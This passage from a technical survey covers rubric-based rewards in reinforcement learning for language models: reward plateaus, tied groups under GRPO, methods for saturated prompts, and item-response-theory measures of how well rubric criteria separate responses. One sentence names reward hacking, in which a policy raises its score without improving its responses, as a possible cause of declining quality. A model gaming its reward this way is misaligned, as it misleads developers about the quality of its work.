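In this formula, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response whose reward is $u$. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ is largest for the highest rewards, so errors there matter most. For example, at a divergence of 1.61 nats, $\beta$ is about 0.074. About 74% of the trained policy's responses then come from the top tenth by reward and only 0.1% from the bottom half, so it hardly matters whether the reward ranks the bottom half correctly.

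Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates for several patterns of reward error. When the reward ranked the best responses in reverse order, the win rate looked acceptable at small divergences but collapsed at larger ones. When the reward ranked only the top 10% correctly, the win rate quickly approached the best possible curve at moderate divergences. With the top 40% ranked correctly, the win rate was close to the best possible even in the worst case.

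However, the theorem does not cover a saturated rubric, which gives the best responses the same score. It assumes that rewards have the same even spread as true quality, which rules out ties such as a fifth of all responses sharing one score. The theorem does apply to a reward that ranks the best responses in the wrong order.

Suppose the reward is correct up to the 80th percentile and then stops rising, so that the best fifth of responses all get the same reward. Training can't favor one of these responses over another, however weak the penalty is. As the penalty weakens, the policy gets closer to writing only these responses, in their original proportions. Their average percentile is 90, so the win rate can't exceed 0.90. The divergence from the starting model approaches but can't exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats.

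The table compares this plateau with other rewards, using the formulas above.

| Reward (illustration) | Win rate at 1.61 nats | Win rate at 3 nats | Limit as the penalty vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Worst fifth in reverse order | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Best fifth in reverse order | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| No increase above the 80th percentile | 0.90 (limit) | Not reached | 0.90 |

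At 1.61 nats, the plateau makes the result only about three percentage points worse. The loss grows later, because the correct reward can keep improving the policy after the flat one no longer can. A reversed ranking is worse than a plateau, since further training shifts the policy toward the weaker of the best responses.

Real training can combine a plateau with a decline in quality. In the longer runs by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse. A plateau alone would only have stopped the improvement, so something else must have lowered quality. Possible causes include judging errors among near-ties and reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its responses.

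### What discarding tied groups achieves

The most common response to advantage collapse is to discard the tied groups. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a widely used version called dynamic sampling. The algorithm keeps sampling answers to new problems, dropping every problem that the policy got always right or always wrong, until the batch is full. When the researchers added this step to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, as the last of five changes, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 42 to 50.

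Discarding tied groups avoids computing updates that teach the policy nothing and keeps those groups from diluting the batch. But the policy still has to generate the responses, and the judge has to grade them, before a tie can be detected. If 45% of groups tie, each useful group takes about 1.8 attempts, and if 90% tie, it takes ten. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems with all answers correct kept rising during training, so the number of attempts needed tends to grow.

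*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes very easy and very hard prompts likely to drop out, which biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. It samples more responses for the harder prompts.

Dropping a math problem that the policy always solves may lose little, since a correct final answer can't be improved. But full marks on a rubric may only mean that the criteria are too easy. Answers A and B about the red foot tie on the five-criterion rubric, although only B gives the warning signs. Dynamic sampling would discard a group of answers like these, so the policy wouldn't be trained on the questions where good answers could become excellent.

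Filtering out exact ties also leaves near-ties in the training data. With ten criteria and a pass rate of 0.99, 55% of groups remain after filtering, and in about two-thirds of those only one response falls short of a perfect score. The remaining training signal then depends largely on single verdicts, which dividing by the standard deviation amplifies.

### Getting a signal from saturated prompts

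Several methods from 2026 try to reuse saturated prompts. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on about 4,300 math problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts. They trained two sizes of the same model and averaged each one's scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training on saturated problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
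|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Extra score for the quality of the reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards in each group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Exploratory sampling (Mixed-CUTS) | 30.9 | 36.8 |

The deliberately wrong solutions worked best at both model sizes. The policy writes them when instructed to, and they replace two ordinary responses. Ordinary GRPO also helped the larger model, perhaps because a model that solves a problem eight times out of eight may still occasionally fail it during training.

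The imaginary zeros give every real response a positive advantage without adding information about which is better. They helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. He and colleagues had better results with a related method that adds made-up rewards only when collapse is frequent, reporting gains of four to six percentage points over GRPO. But their training problems were of intermediate difficulty, so the collapsed groups included all-wrong ones as well as saturated ones.

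Mixed-CUTS, from *Too Correct to Learn* (2026), samples half of each group of attempts with less predictable wording, in the hope that some of those attempts fail. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the model partway through one of its own rare wrong solutions, at a point from which it recovers about half the time. This raised the average score on five math benchmarks from 40.6 to 44.5. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7, and training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems reached 44.0. *EchoRL* (2026) trains again on the most uncertain steps of successful solutions.

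Most of these methods bring failures back into the group, which works in mathematics because the policy can still learn from them. Adding failures would not fix a coarse rubric. Suppose a group contains three responses like answer A, three like answer B and two deliberately bad ones that score 0.6. The rewards now differ, and the bad responses get an advantage of −1.73. But A and B both get +0.58, so training still does not favor the answer with the warning signs.

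The reward can separate A from B only if it includes new information about quality. In mathematics, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) scores the reasoning behind correct answers, so two correct solutions can earn different rewards. *ARBOR* (2026) uses rubrics to score an agent's search strategy and adds those scores to a reward based on whether the agent found the right answer. The added scores created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups that had tied, but they helped most in groups where every answer was wrong.

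## Measuring how well a rubric separates responses

When a group of responses ties, the rubric has failed to separate them, but the tie doesn't show which criteria failed or whether the same rubric would separate other responses. Several simple statistics help answer both questions, and most need only the judge's verdicts.

### Pass rates, spread and ties

Let $c_{ig}$ be 1 if response $g$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. In a group of $G$ responses, the pass rate of the criterion is

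$$p_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}c_{ig}$$

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) explains that exam developers call the pass rate item facility. A criterion separates the most pairs of responses at a pass rate of 0.5, but the better responses may be the ones that fail. The pass rate also depends on the sample. In a mixed batch, it may be 0.5 even though every strong response meets the criterion.

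For the whole rubric, the standard deviation of the scores $r_g$ within a group measures their spread:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(r_g-\bar r)^2}$$

The tie rate counts the pairs that the rubric fails to separate, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance:

$$T=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h}\mathbf{1}\left[\,|r_g-r_h|\le\varepsilon\,\right]$$

These two measures can disagree, as three made-up groups of eight show.

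| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Tie rate, no tolerance | Tie rate, tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1.00, one at 0.00 | 0.33 | 75% | 75% |
| Four at 1.00, four at 0.90 | 0.05 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and so on up to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0% | 89% |

The first group has by far the largest standard deviation, but all of it comes from one failed response, and the seven good responses are tied. The third group has no exact ties, but its gaps of 0.01 are meaningful only if the judge is accurate enough to detect differences that small.

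The tolerance can therefore decide the result. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, fix it in advance for each task, along with a rule for handling two scores that fall within it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead picks the tolerance that makes scores tie about as often as human graders call a tie. This avoids requiring distinctions that people don't make.

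### Comparing one criterion with the rest

A developer can also check whether the responses that meet a criterion do well on the rest of the rubric. If $R_g$ is the total number of points that response $g$ earns, the item-rest correlation is

$$d_i=\operatorname{corr}\left(c_{ig},\;R_g-w_i c_{ig}\right)$$

The formula subtracts the criterion's own points because the criterion would otherwise correlate partly with itself. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same statistic to 30 test scenarios and follows a common convention in counting a correlation of 0.4 or more as excellent. Twenty-three scenarios reached that level. But each correlation came from only seven models, and with so few, an unrelated scenario would exceed 0.4 by chance nearly one time in five.

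The measure works worst under a ceiling effect, when it is most needed. Answers A and B about the red foot both meet all five generic criteria, so they have the same total on the rest of the rubric. The correlation for the warning-signs criterion, the only one that separates them, is therefore undefined. If the longer version of answer B replaces the original and loses the point for concision, the correlation becomes negative. Säuberli and colleagues note that exam developers may remove a question with low discrimination, but doing so here would delete the most useful criterion.

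Correlations also shrink when the responses are all of similar quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this for KR-20, a measure of how consistently the criteria in a rubric agree with each other. For $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is approximately

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

Zhu simulated a judge that got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, and varied only how much the responses differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when every response had the same underlying quality to 0.68 when quality varied most. A developer who tests a rubric on a mix of terrible and excellent responses may therefore get a high KR-20 that would fall close to zero on the excellent responses alone.

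### Spread between models and judging noise

For a benchmark, the question is whether the gaps between models are larger than the noise in their scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divide the largest gap between any two models by the noise:

$$\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{s_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average score of model $j$. They first divide both quantities by an average score, which largely cancels out in the ratio. They tested whether rankings of small models, each trained on a different dataset, predicted the rankings of larger models trained on the same datasets. Across benchmarks, the ratio of spread to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of pairs ranked the same way at both sizes. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted this share well.

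Their noise is the variation between the last few checkpoints of a training run. For a rubric, a developer would also need to measure judging noise by having the judge score the same responses several times. Even a little noise could reorder the five OpenAI models on HealthBench Consensus, because their scores are within 0.5 points of each other.

Only two models determine the numerator of this measure, so adding one very poor model to the comparison raises the ratio without making the rubric any better at separating the best models. An average over thousands of questions can also rank two models reliably even if their answers to most individual questions tie. That is enough for a leaderboard but of little use to GRPO, which learns from differences in score between responses to the same question.

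Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, apply a similar idea to individual criteria. They measure how much a criterion's score varies between two responses under one judge, which should be high, and how much it varies between judges for the same response, which should be low. When they selected criteria on these measures alone, 17.84% of those selected were invalid for the task, so doing well on both measures doesn't guarantee that a criterion is about quality.

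### Accuracy in ranking pairs

The most direct test uses pairs in which experts have already identified the better response. If $q_g$ is the expert score of response $g$, pairwise accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{g<h}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(r_g-r_h)=\operatorname{sign}(q_g-q_h)\right]$$

*GenRubric* (2026) uses this formula on eight responses per question, which make 28 pairs. A tie counts as an error if the experts ranked one response higher, and a ranking counts as an error if the experts saw a tie. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives half credit for a tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average.

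The choice matters a lot when ties are common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied.

| Treatment of ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67.6% |
| Give half credit | 55.2% |
| Count them as errors | About 20% |

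The last figure follows from the other two. The same scores make the judge look useful in the first row and barely better than chance in the second. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on automatic metrics, recommends reporting ties and correct rankings separately, so that readers can see how often a metric ranks a pair and how often those rankings are correct.

Leaving ties out is particularly misleading near a ceiling. As a rubric saturates, more of the difficult pairs tie and drop out of the calculation, so accuracy can stay high even as the rubric separates fewer pairs. Correlations have a similar problem, because they are undefined when every response to a question gets the same score. *GenRubric* excludes such questions, although they are the ones on which the rubric failed completely.

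The pairs also need to come from strong responses. When Landesberg had the same judge compare two responses directly, accuracy was 94.1% for pairs with large differences in quality and 66.3% for pairs with small ones. Performance on a test set full of easy pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a rubric will separate good responses. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) builds a harder test from pairs of almost identical medical answers, one of which has been made slightly worse. Rubrics helped, but even with the best ones, the judge gave the better answer a higher score in less than 40% of pairs.

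Such tests require a reliable ranking of the strong responses, which is expensive and sometimes impossible to get. If experts can't agree on which of two responses is better, the pair has no correct ranking for the rubric to match.

The comparisons should also be between responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 once differences between prompts were removed. The judge's scores mostly reflected which prompts tend to get poor answers.

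### Why a low average is not enough

A rubric can produce low average scores and still fail to separate responses. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the standard deviation can be anything from 0 to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. A mean of 0.98 limits it to 0.14, so a very high average is evidence that the rubric separates responses poorly. A mean of 0.5 allows any value from 0 to 0.5, including no separation at all. For example, if every response meets all five of a rubric's criteria, adding five impossible ones would lower every score to 0.5 without separating any responses.

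Even when the average score is well below the maximum, a rubric often contains criteria that don't separate any of the responses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tested three models on four sets of rubrics. Depending on the model and the rubrics, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Yet before training on these rubrics, one of the models earned only about 70% of the available points.

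### Item response theory

All the measures so far depend on which responses are in the sample. Item response theory, which exam developers use to place test-takers and questions on a common scale, tries to separate the two. Each response has a quality $\theta$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a response meets a criterion is

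$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A criterion's difficulty is the quality at which responses meet it half the time. Its discrimination, $a$, determines how sharply the pass rate rises around that point, where the slope of the curve is $a/4$. The quality scale has no natural units, so researchers often set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A response with a quality of 3 is then three standard deviations better than average.

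Fisher information measures how much a verdict on the criterion reveals about quality near a given level. It equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the verdict, $P(1-P)$. Since the slope of this curve is $aP(1-P)$, the information is

$$I(\theta)=\frac{\left[aP(1-P)\right]^2}{P(1-P)}=a^2P(\theta)\left(1-P(\theta)\right)$$

The product $P(1-P)$ is half the chance that two responses of the same quality get different verdicts, so it shrinks toward zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. If verdicts on different criteria are independent given a response's quality, the information from each criterion adds up, and the standard error of the estimated quality is about $1/\sqrt{\text{total information}}$.

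Take two criteria that both have a discrimination of 1.5. One has a difficulty of 0 and the other a difficulty of 3.

| Quality of response | Pass rate, difficulty 0 | Information, difficulty 0 | Pass rate, difficulty 3 | Information, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

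At quality 0, the easier criterion provides information of $1.5^2\times0.5\times0.5=0.56$. At quality 3, its pass rate is 0.989, and the information falls to $1.5^2\times0.989\times0.011=0.024$. About 23 such criteria would provide as much information at quality 3 as one criterion of difficulty 3.

Responses of quality 2.5 and 3.5 meet the easier criterion 98% and 99% of the time, respectively, so it hardly ever separates them. The harder criterion separates them more often, because they meet it 32% and 68% of the time.

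A rubric with ten of the easier criteria estimates quality with a standard error of about 0.4 for average responses but 2.0 for responses at quality 3. A rubric's discriminability therefore depends on the quality of the responses and falls as they improve.

Making a criterion sharper doesn't help separate strong responses if the criterion is too easy, because a sharp criterion separates responses well only within a narrow range of quality. For example, doubling the discrimination of the easier criterion to 3 raises its information at quality 0 from 0.56 to 2.25, but lowers it at quality 3 from 0.024 to 0.001.

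Fitted values from real criteria show the same pattern. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had a judge apply five yes-or-no criteria to documents retrieved by search systems, then estimated each criterion's difficulty and discrimination. The last two columns are calculated from their estimates using the information formula.

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information at quality 0 | Information at quality 4 |
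|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic is related to the query | −2.57 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| The document contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| It discusses the particular thing in the query | −0.25 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| It answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The criterion about depth has the lowest discrimination of the five and is the least informative at quality 0, but at quality 4 it provides more information than the other four combined. A developer who ranked criteria by discrimination alone would drop the depth criterion first.

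A single figure for a whole rubric, such as marginal reliability, loses this detail. Marginal reliability is the variance of estimated quality divided by that variance plus the average squared standard error. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to assess judges and treat values above 0.7 as acceptable. But the value also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the squared standard error is 0.18, as it is for ten well-targeted criteria in the example above, reliability is 0.85 when quality has a variance of 1, but 0.36 when the responses are more alike and the variance is only 0.1. Zhu objects for this reason to reading a low value as a defect in the judge.

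### CalibratedRubric

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to choose a small set of criteria from a large pool. It checks whether judges agree on each criterion, estimates how much information the criterion provides, and then adds criteria one at a time.

They were trying to improve on a stricter procedure, used for a benchmark of financial research reports. It kept a criterion only if every judge agreed about every system's report, and at least one system passed and another failed. The first condition becomes harder to satisfy as more systems join the benchmark. If each of $K$ judges independently makes errors at rate $e$, the chance that they all agree on the reports of $M$ systems is

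$$\left[(1-e)^K+e^K\right]^M$$

About 25% of criteria, however informative they are, survive with three judges, an error rate of 4.5% and ten systems. With 40 systems, only 0.4% survive. Among 843 criteria, the share that met both conditions peaked at 22% with four systems and fell to 16% with twelve.

**Agreement between judges.** CalibratedRubric replaces unanimity with an estimated probability of agreement. If all judges agree on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of $n_{\text{total}}$ responses, the estimate is

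$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, starting from the assumption that every probability of agreement is equally likely. At the strictest threshold tested, a criterion needs an estimate of at least 0.80 to be kept. Agreement between the judges on 13 of 15 responses is enough, since it gives 14/17, or 0.82, but agreement on 12 gives only 0.76. Perfect agreement on just two responses gives 0.75, which is also too low, because two responses are too little evidence.

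Filtering at 0.80 improved agreement with reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| Criteria | Source of reference labels | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decision support | Language model | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Financial evidence | Language model | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| High-risk legal tasks | People | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The first two gains are somewhat circular, since the filter keeps criteria on which language models agree with each other. The filter also removed more than half of the criteria in both sets, keeping 286 of 624 for decision support and 81 of 195 for evidence. The legal result is more persuasive because people supplied the labels, though the language models were more lenient, passing 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people.

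The test needs at least three judges, and it produced no gain on HealthBench, where only two were available. It also doesn't measure whether a criterion separates responses. Judges can easily agree that every response meets a saturated criterion, so that criterion may get one of the highest agreement scores.

In the second step, Chen and colleagues deal with that problem by fitting the two-parameter model and calculating each criterion's information at 41 levels of quality from −4 to 4. Criteria that every system meets or every system fails get zero information. Because there are few systems to learn from, a criterion that happened to split them perfectly could get an infinite discrimination estimate, so the method pulls extreme estimates toward typical values.

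A simpler model, in which all criteria have the same discrimination, fitted the data better relative to its complexity in five of the six sets tested. In the sixth, the two standard tests gave conflicting results. The data therefore give little support to the discrimination estimates for individual criteria, and most of the benefit probably comes from matching the difficulty of the criteria to the systems.

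**Assembly.** Simply taking the most informative criteria could produce a rubric full of criteria that all work at the same level. CalibratedRubric instead tries to maximize

$$U(S)=\sum_{g=1}^{41}\pi_g\log\left(1+I_S(\theta_g)\right)$$

where $I_S(\theta_g)$ is the total information that the chosen set $S$ provides at quality level $\theta_g$, and $\pi_g$ is the weight of that level. At each step, the method adds the criterion that increases $U$ most. The logarithm reduces the value of information where there is already plenty. Adding 0.5 at a level that has none increases the logarithm by 0.41, but adding it at a level that already has 3 increases it by only 0.12. This step-by-step procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible $U$ for a rubric of the same size.

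The weights follow a normal distribution, so only about 2% of the total weight falls above quality 2. This makes sense for ranking a broad range of systems, but to separate the best responses, a developer would need to move the weights toward the top. Otherwise, the method would mostly choose criteria that separate average responses.

To test the selection, they repeatedly split the criteria in half, chose a rubric from one half, and checked whether it ranked systems in the same order as the other half. The scores below summarize the rank correlation over twelve rubric sizes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

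| Criteria | Responses compared | CalibratedRubric | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial evidence | 15 systems | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Financial decision support | 15 systems | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Other evidence tasks | 6 systems | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Other high-risk tasks | 6 systems | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Creative tasks | 6 systems | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| High-risk legal tasks | 1,314 outputs | 0.32 | 0.21 |

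For financial decision support, 49 selected criteria reached a correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. For financial evidence, 28 selected criteria were enough, while random selection needed 51. Most of the gain comes from choosing criteria by how informative they are. Spreading that information across levels of quality added less than 0.01 over taking the most informative criteria, and the improvement was statistically significant only in the two financial sets.

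These results show that a short rubric can reproduce the ranking from a long one. If the long rubric is too easy for the best systems, the short one will be too. The method can choose only from the criteria in the pool, and it rates a criterion that no system meets yet as having zero information, even if the next generation of systems would meet it.

The results for individual responses were much weaker. On the legal tasks, the method could confidently separate fewer than 10% of pairs of outputs. It could sort six systems into only one or two tiers.

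Chen and colleagues also adapt the scoring to the type of task, for example by giving actionable advice five times the usual weight in decision support. The gap between the best and worst financial systems was about 95 points out of 100, and it shrank to 84 when they assigned 30% of tasks to the wrong type. But the worst system scored almost zero, and without it the gap would be about 68 points. The systems in fourth and fifth place were less than 0.1 points apart. The adapted scores had the same rank correlation with human judgments as ordinary pass-or-fail scores, 0.88.

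### What the model assumes

Item response theory assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That assumption can fail even in a short rubric. For example, the longer version of answer B is better on warning signs and worse on concision, and a single number can't represent both. If a rubric contains many such trade-offs, the fitted quality may mostly reflect whichever kind of criterion is most common. Useful criteria of another kind will then seem to have low discrimination. In CalibratedRubric, the share of criteria that fitted the model poorly ranged from 0.2% to 19%, with the clearest problems in decision support.

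The model also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Suppose a rubric contains ten rewordings of the criterion about warning signs, each with an information value of 0.56. The values sum to 5.6, which gives a standard error of about 0.4. But if the judge always gives the ten criteria the same verdict, they provide no more information than one, and the true standard error is about 1.3. Language models often write overlapping criteria, so their rubrics can seem much more precise than they are.

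Two studies checked whether criteria still overlap after accounting for response quality. Schmidt and colleagues used five deliberately different criteria. Accounting for quality reduced the average correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.12, which suggests that one underlying quality explained most of the overlap. Yazdani and colleagues, who use fitted quality as a training reward, found that it explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Pairs with similar wording were redundant 3 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict, while pairs with very different wording were not redundant more often than chance. Chen and colleagues left the standard check for such dependence to future work.

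The judges must also be independent of each other, or shared mistakes will look like agreement. Even consistent judges may apply a criterion differently from people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with separate terms for the quality of a summary, the severity of each judge and the severity of each criterion. After accounting for all three, they found only a weak correlation (0.145) between how erratic language models' ratings of a case were and how erratic people's were. A difficulty estimated from a language model's verdicts therefore measures how hard it is to satisfy that model, not necessarily a human judge.

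Judging errors matter most at the top of the scale. Under the two-parameter curve, a good enough response almost always passes, so each failure is strong evidence of lower quality. When Yazdani and colleagues had a judge repeat every verdict three times, 1.3% of verdicts differed from the majority. At quality 3, the easier criterion in the worked example has a true failure rate of 1.1%. If a judge wrongly failed responses at a similar rate, about half the failures would be mistakes, and the criterion's information would fall below 0.024.

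Finally, the estimates need enough data. Säuberli and colleagues note that exam developers pilot questions on hundreds or thousands of people, while CalibratedRubric usually had data from 6 or 15 systems. The estimates are least certain where there are few responses, and for a new, stronger model that is the top of the quality scale. If no response in the data has a quality near 3, the information there is extrapolated from the curve, and only responses from a stronger model can test it.

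## Telling a coarse rubric from similar responses or a weak judge

Two responses can get the same score because the criteria are too coarse to capture the difference between them, because the responses are equally good, or because the judge missed a difference that the criteria cover. Answers A and B about the red foot tie on the five generic criteria because none of those criteria covers warning signs. Two paraphrases of answer A would tie on any sensible rubric. A and B could also tie on the six-criterion rubric if the judge accepted A's advice to see the surgeon "sooner if it gets worse" as a list of warning signs.

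New criteria help only if the rubric is too coarse. If the responses are equally good, a finer criterion can separate them only on something that doesn't matter, and a judge that misapplies the existing criteria will probably misapply new ones too.

The level of the top models' scores doesn't show why they are so close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark stagnant if the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if they are also close to the highest achievable score. Coarse criteria, similar responses or a weak judge could produce either pattern.

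### Do the responses differ?

RACE, the training method by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, sorts rollout groups automatically. It finds groups whose rewards have a very low standard deviation or a very high tie rate, then measures how much the responses in those groups vary in wording and meaning.

For wording, RACE counts trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words, and divides the number of different trigrams in the group by the total number:

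$$d_{\text{tri}}=\frac{\text{number of different trigrams}}{\text{total number of trigrams}}$$

Eight identical responses of 100 words contain 784 trigrams, at most 98 of them distinct, so the ratio of distinct to total trigrams is at most 0.125. If no trigram occurs twice, the ratio is 1.

To measure how much the responses differ in meaning, RACE uses a separate model to convert each one into a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and RACE averages this distance over all pairs in the group. The average is 0 if all the vectors point the same way.

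| Rewards in the group | Variety of the responses | RACE's label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Not considered | Informative | Updates the policy |
| Nearly equal | Low in both wording and meaning | Diversity-collapsed | None |
| Nearly equal | High in wording, meaning or both | Rubric-failed | Saved to train the rubric writer |

This rule can fail because answers can vary in wording without varying in quality. Eight answers to the patient could give the same explanation and advice in eight different styles. Their high trigram ratio alone would put the group in the last row, and the rubric writer would then practice finding differences between equally good answers.

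RACE can also miss a rubric that is too coarse. Suppose eight answers are nearly identical, except that four add a sentence about going to an emergency room if the calf becomes tender. Both measures of variety would be low, so RACE would ignore the group, even though the rubric gives no credit for the most important sentence. The rule also has no label for a weak judge. If a criterion covers warning signs but the judge overlooks them, RACE still counts a varied group as a rubric failure.

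The number of groups that RACE labels this way is not a reliable estimate of how often rubrics fail either. The method sets its thresholds from the first 50 training steps, then adjusts the reward thresholds to keep the share of excluded groups near a chosen target.

A more direct test is to compare the quality of tied responses side by side. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this for questions that the three strongest reference models had all answered correctly on the first attempt. Comparing pairs of correct answers improved estimates of the models' capability, so answers with equal marks did differ in quality. The benefit shrank under stricter definitions of a saturated question, the strictest of which required every model to answer correctly. This may be because answers to very easy questions have less room to differ.

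### Does rewriting the criteria help?

Another test is to rewrite the criteria and see whether the scores spread out. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) recommend replacing vague criteria with things a judge can count. They treat a large gain as evidence that the rubric was at fault.

Their example is a test of how well models play a character. The first version had a criterion for "how coherent and consistent the response was". A model playing a mildly introverted mathematician gave a confident speech of several paragraphs and got 5 out of 5. The next version had ten more specific criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The last version added five criteria scored from 1 to 10, based on features such as the number of linked reasoning steps and concrete proposals.

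The same judge used both sets of criteria to compare two versions of the Kimi K2 model in six subject areas. The last row is calculated from the reported gaps.

| Average gap between the two models | Older criteria (1 to 5) | New criteria (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| In points | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| As a share of the top score | 26% | 30% |
| As a share of the distance from lowest to highest score | 32.5% | 33.3% |

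The gap in points grew 2.3-fold, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that most of this comes from the longer scale. They report the increase from 26% to 30% as the real gain. This still overstates the gain, because the percentages divide the gap by the top score, while a scale from 1 to 5 spans only four points and a scale from 1 to 10 spans nine. As a share of the span, the average gap barely changed, and the largest gap went from 42% to 41%.

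These results are weak evidence that rewriting criteria can remove a ceiling effect, because the older criteria still separated the models. Even the smallest reported gap was 1.16 points. The new criteria do leave the stronger model room to improve, since it averages between 6.2 and 8.7 out of 10.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether countable criteria help judges agree. One criterion in their emotional-support test covered how severely a model contradicted its persona. The rewritten version gave 10 points for no contradictions, 7 for one, 4 for two, and 1 for three or more. Two strong judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the 20 most disputed conversations five times each with both versions.

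The standard deviation between the strong judges' scores fell from 0.39 points to 0.06, and the judges agreed exactly on 19 conversations. Disagreement for a weak judge with 7 billion parameters stayed at about 3.5 points. In the strong judges' one remaining dispute, Claude usually counted one contradiction and GPT-5.4 counted none, which made a three-point difference on the new scale.

The 85% figure makes the improvement sound larger than it was, because the strong judges were already only a fraction of a point apart. Part of the improvement may come from clarifying which end of the scale was good. The criterion's name refers to severity, but a high score meant few contradictions, and in a larger sample GPT-5.4's scores on it correlated negatively with Claude's.

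Huang and colleagues call a ceiling fixable if a better rubric can remove it and structural if it can't. Their paper is inconsistent about what causes structural ceilings, attributing them to a weak judge in the main text and to models that behave alike in the appendix on role-play. A developer who rewrites the rubric and still sees a ceiling therefore can't tell whether to replace the judge or accept that the models are tied.

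### Is there room above the best model?

Huang and colleagues use a safety criterion as their example of models that behave alike. Models are scored on whether they recognize signs of a crisis and refer the person to professional help, and leading models averaged 9.6 out of 10. They conclude that safety training has made the models uniform, but a criterion that is too easy would produce the same scores.

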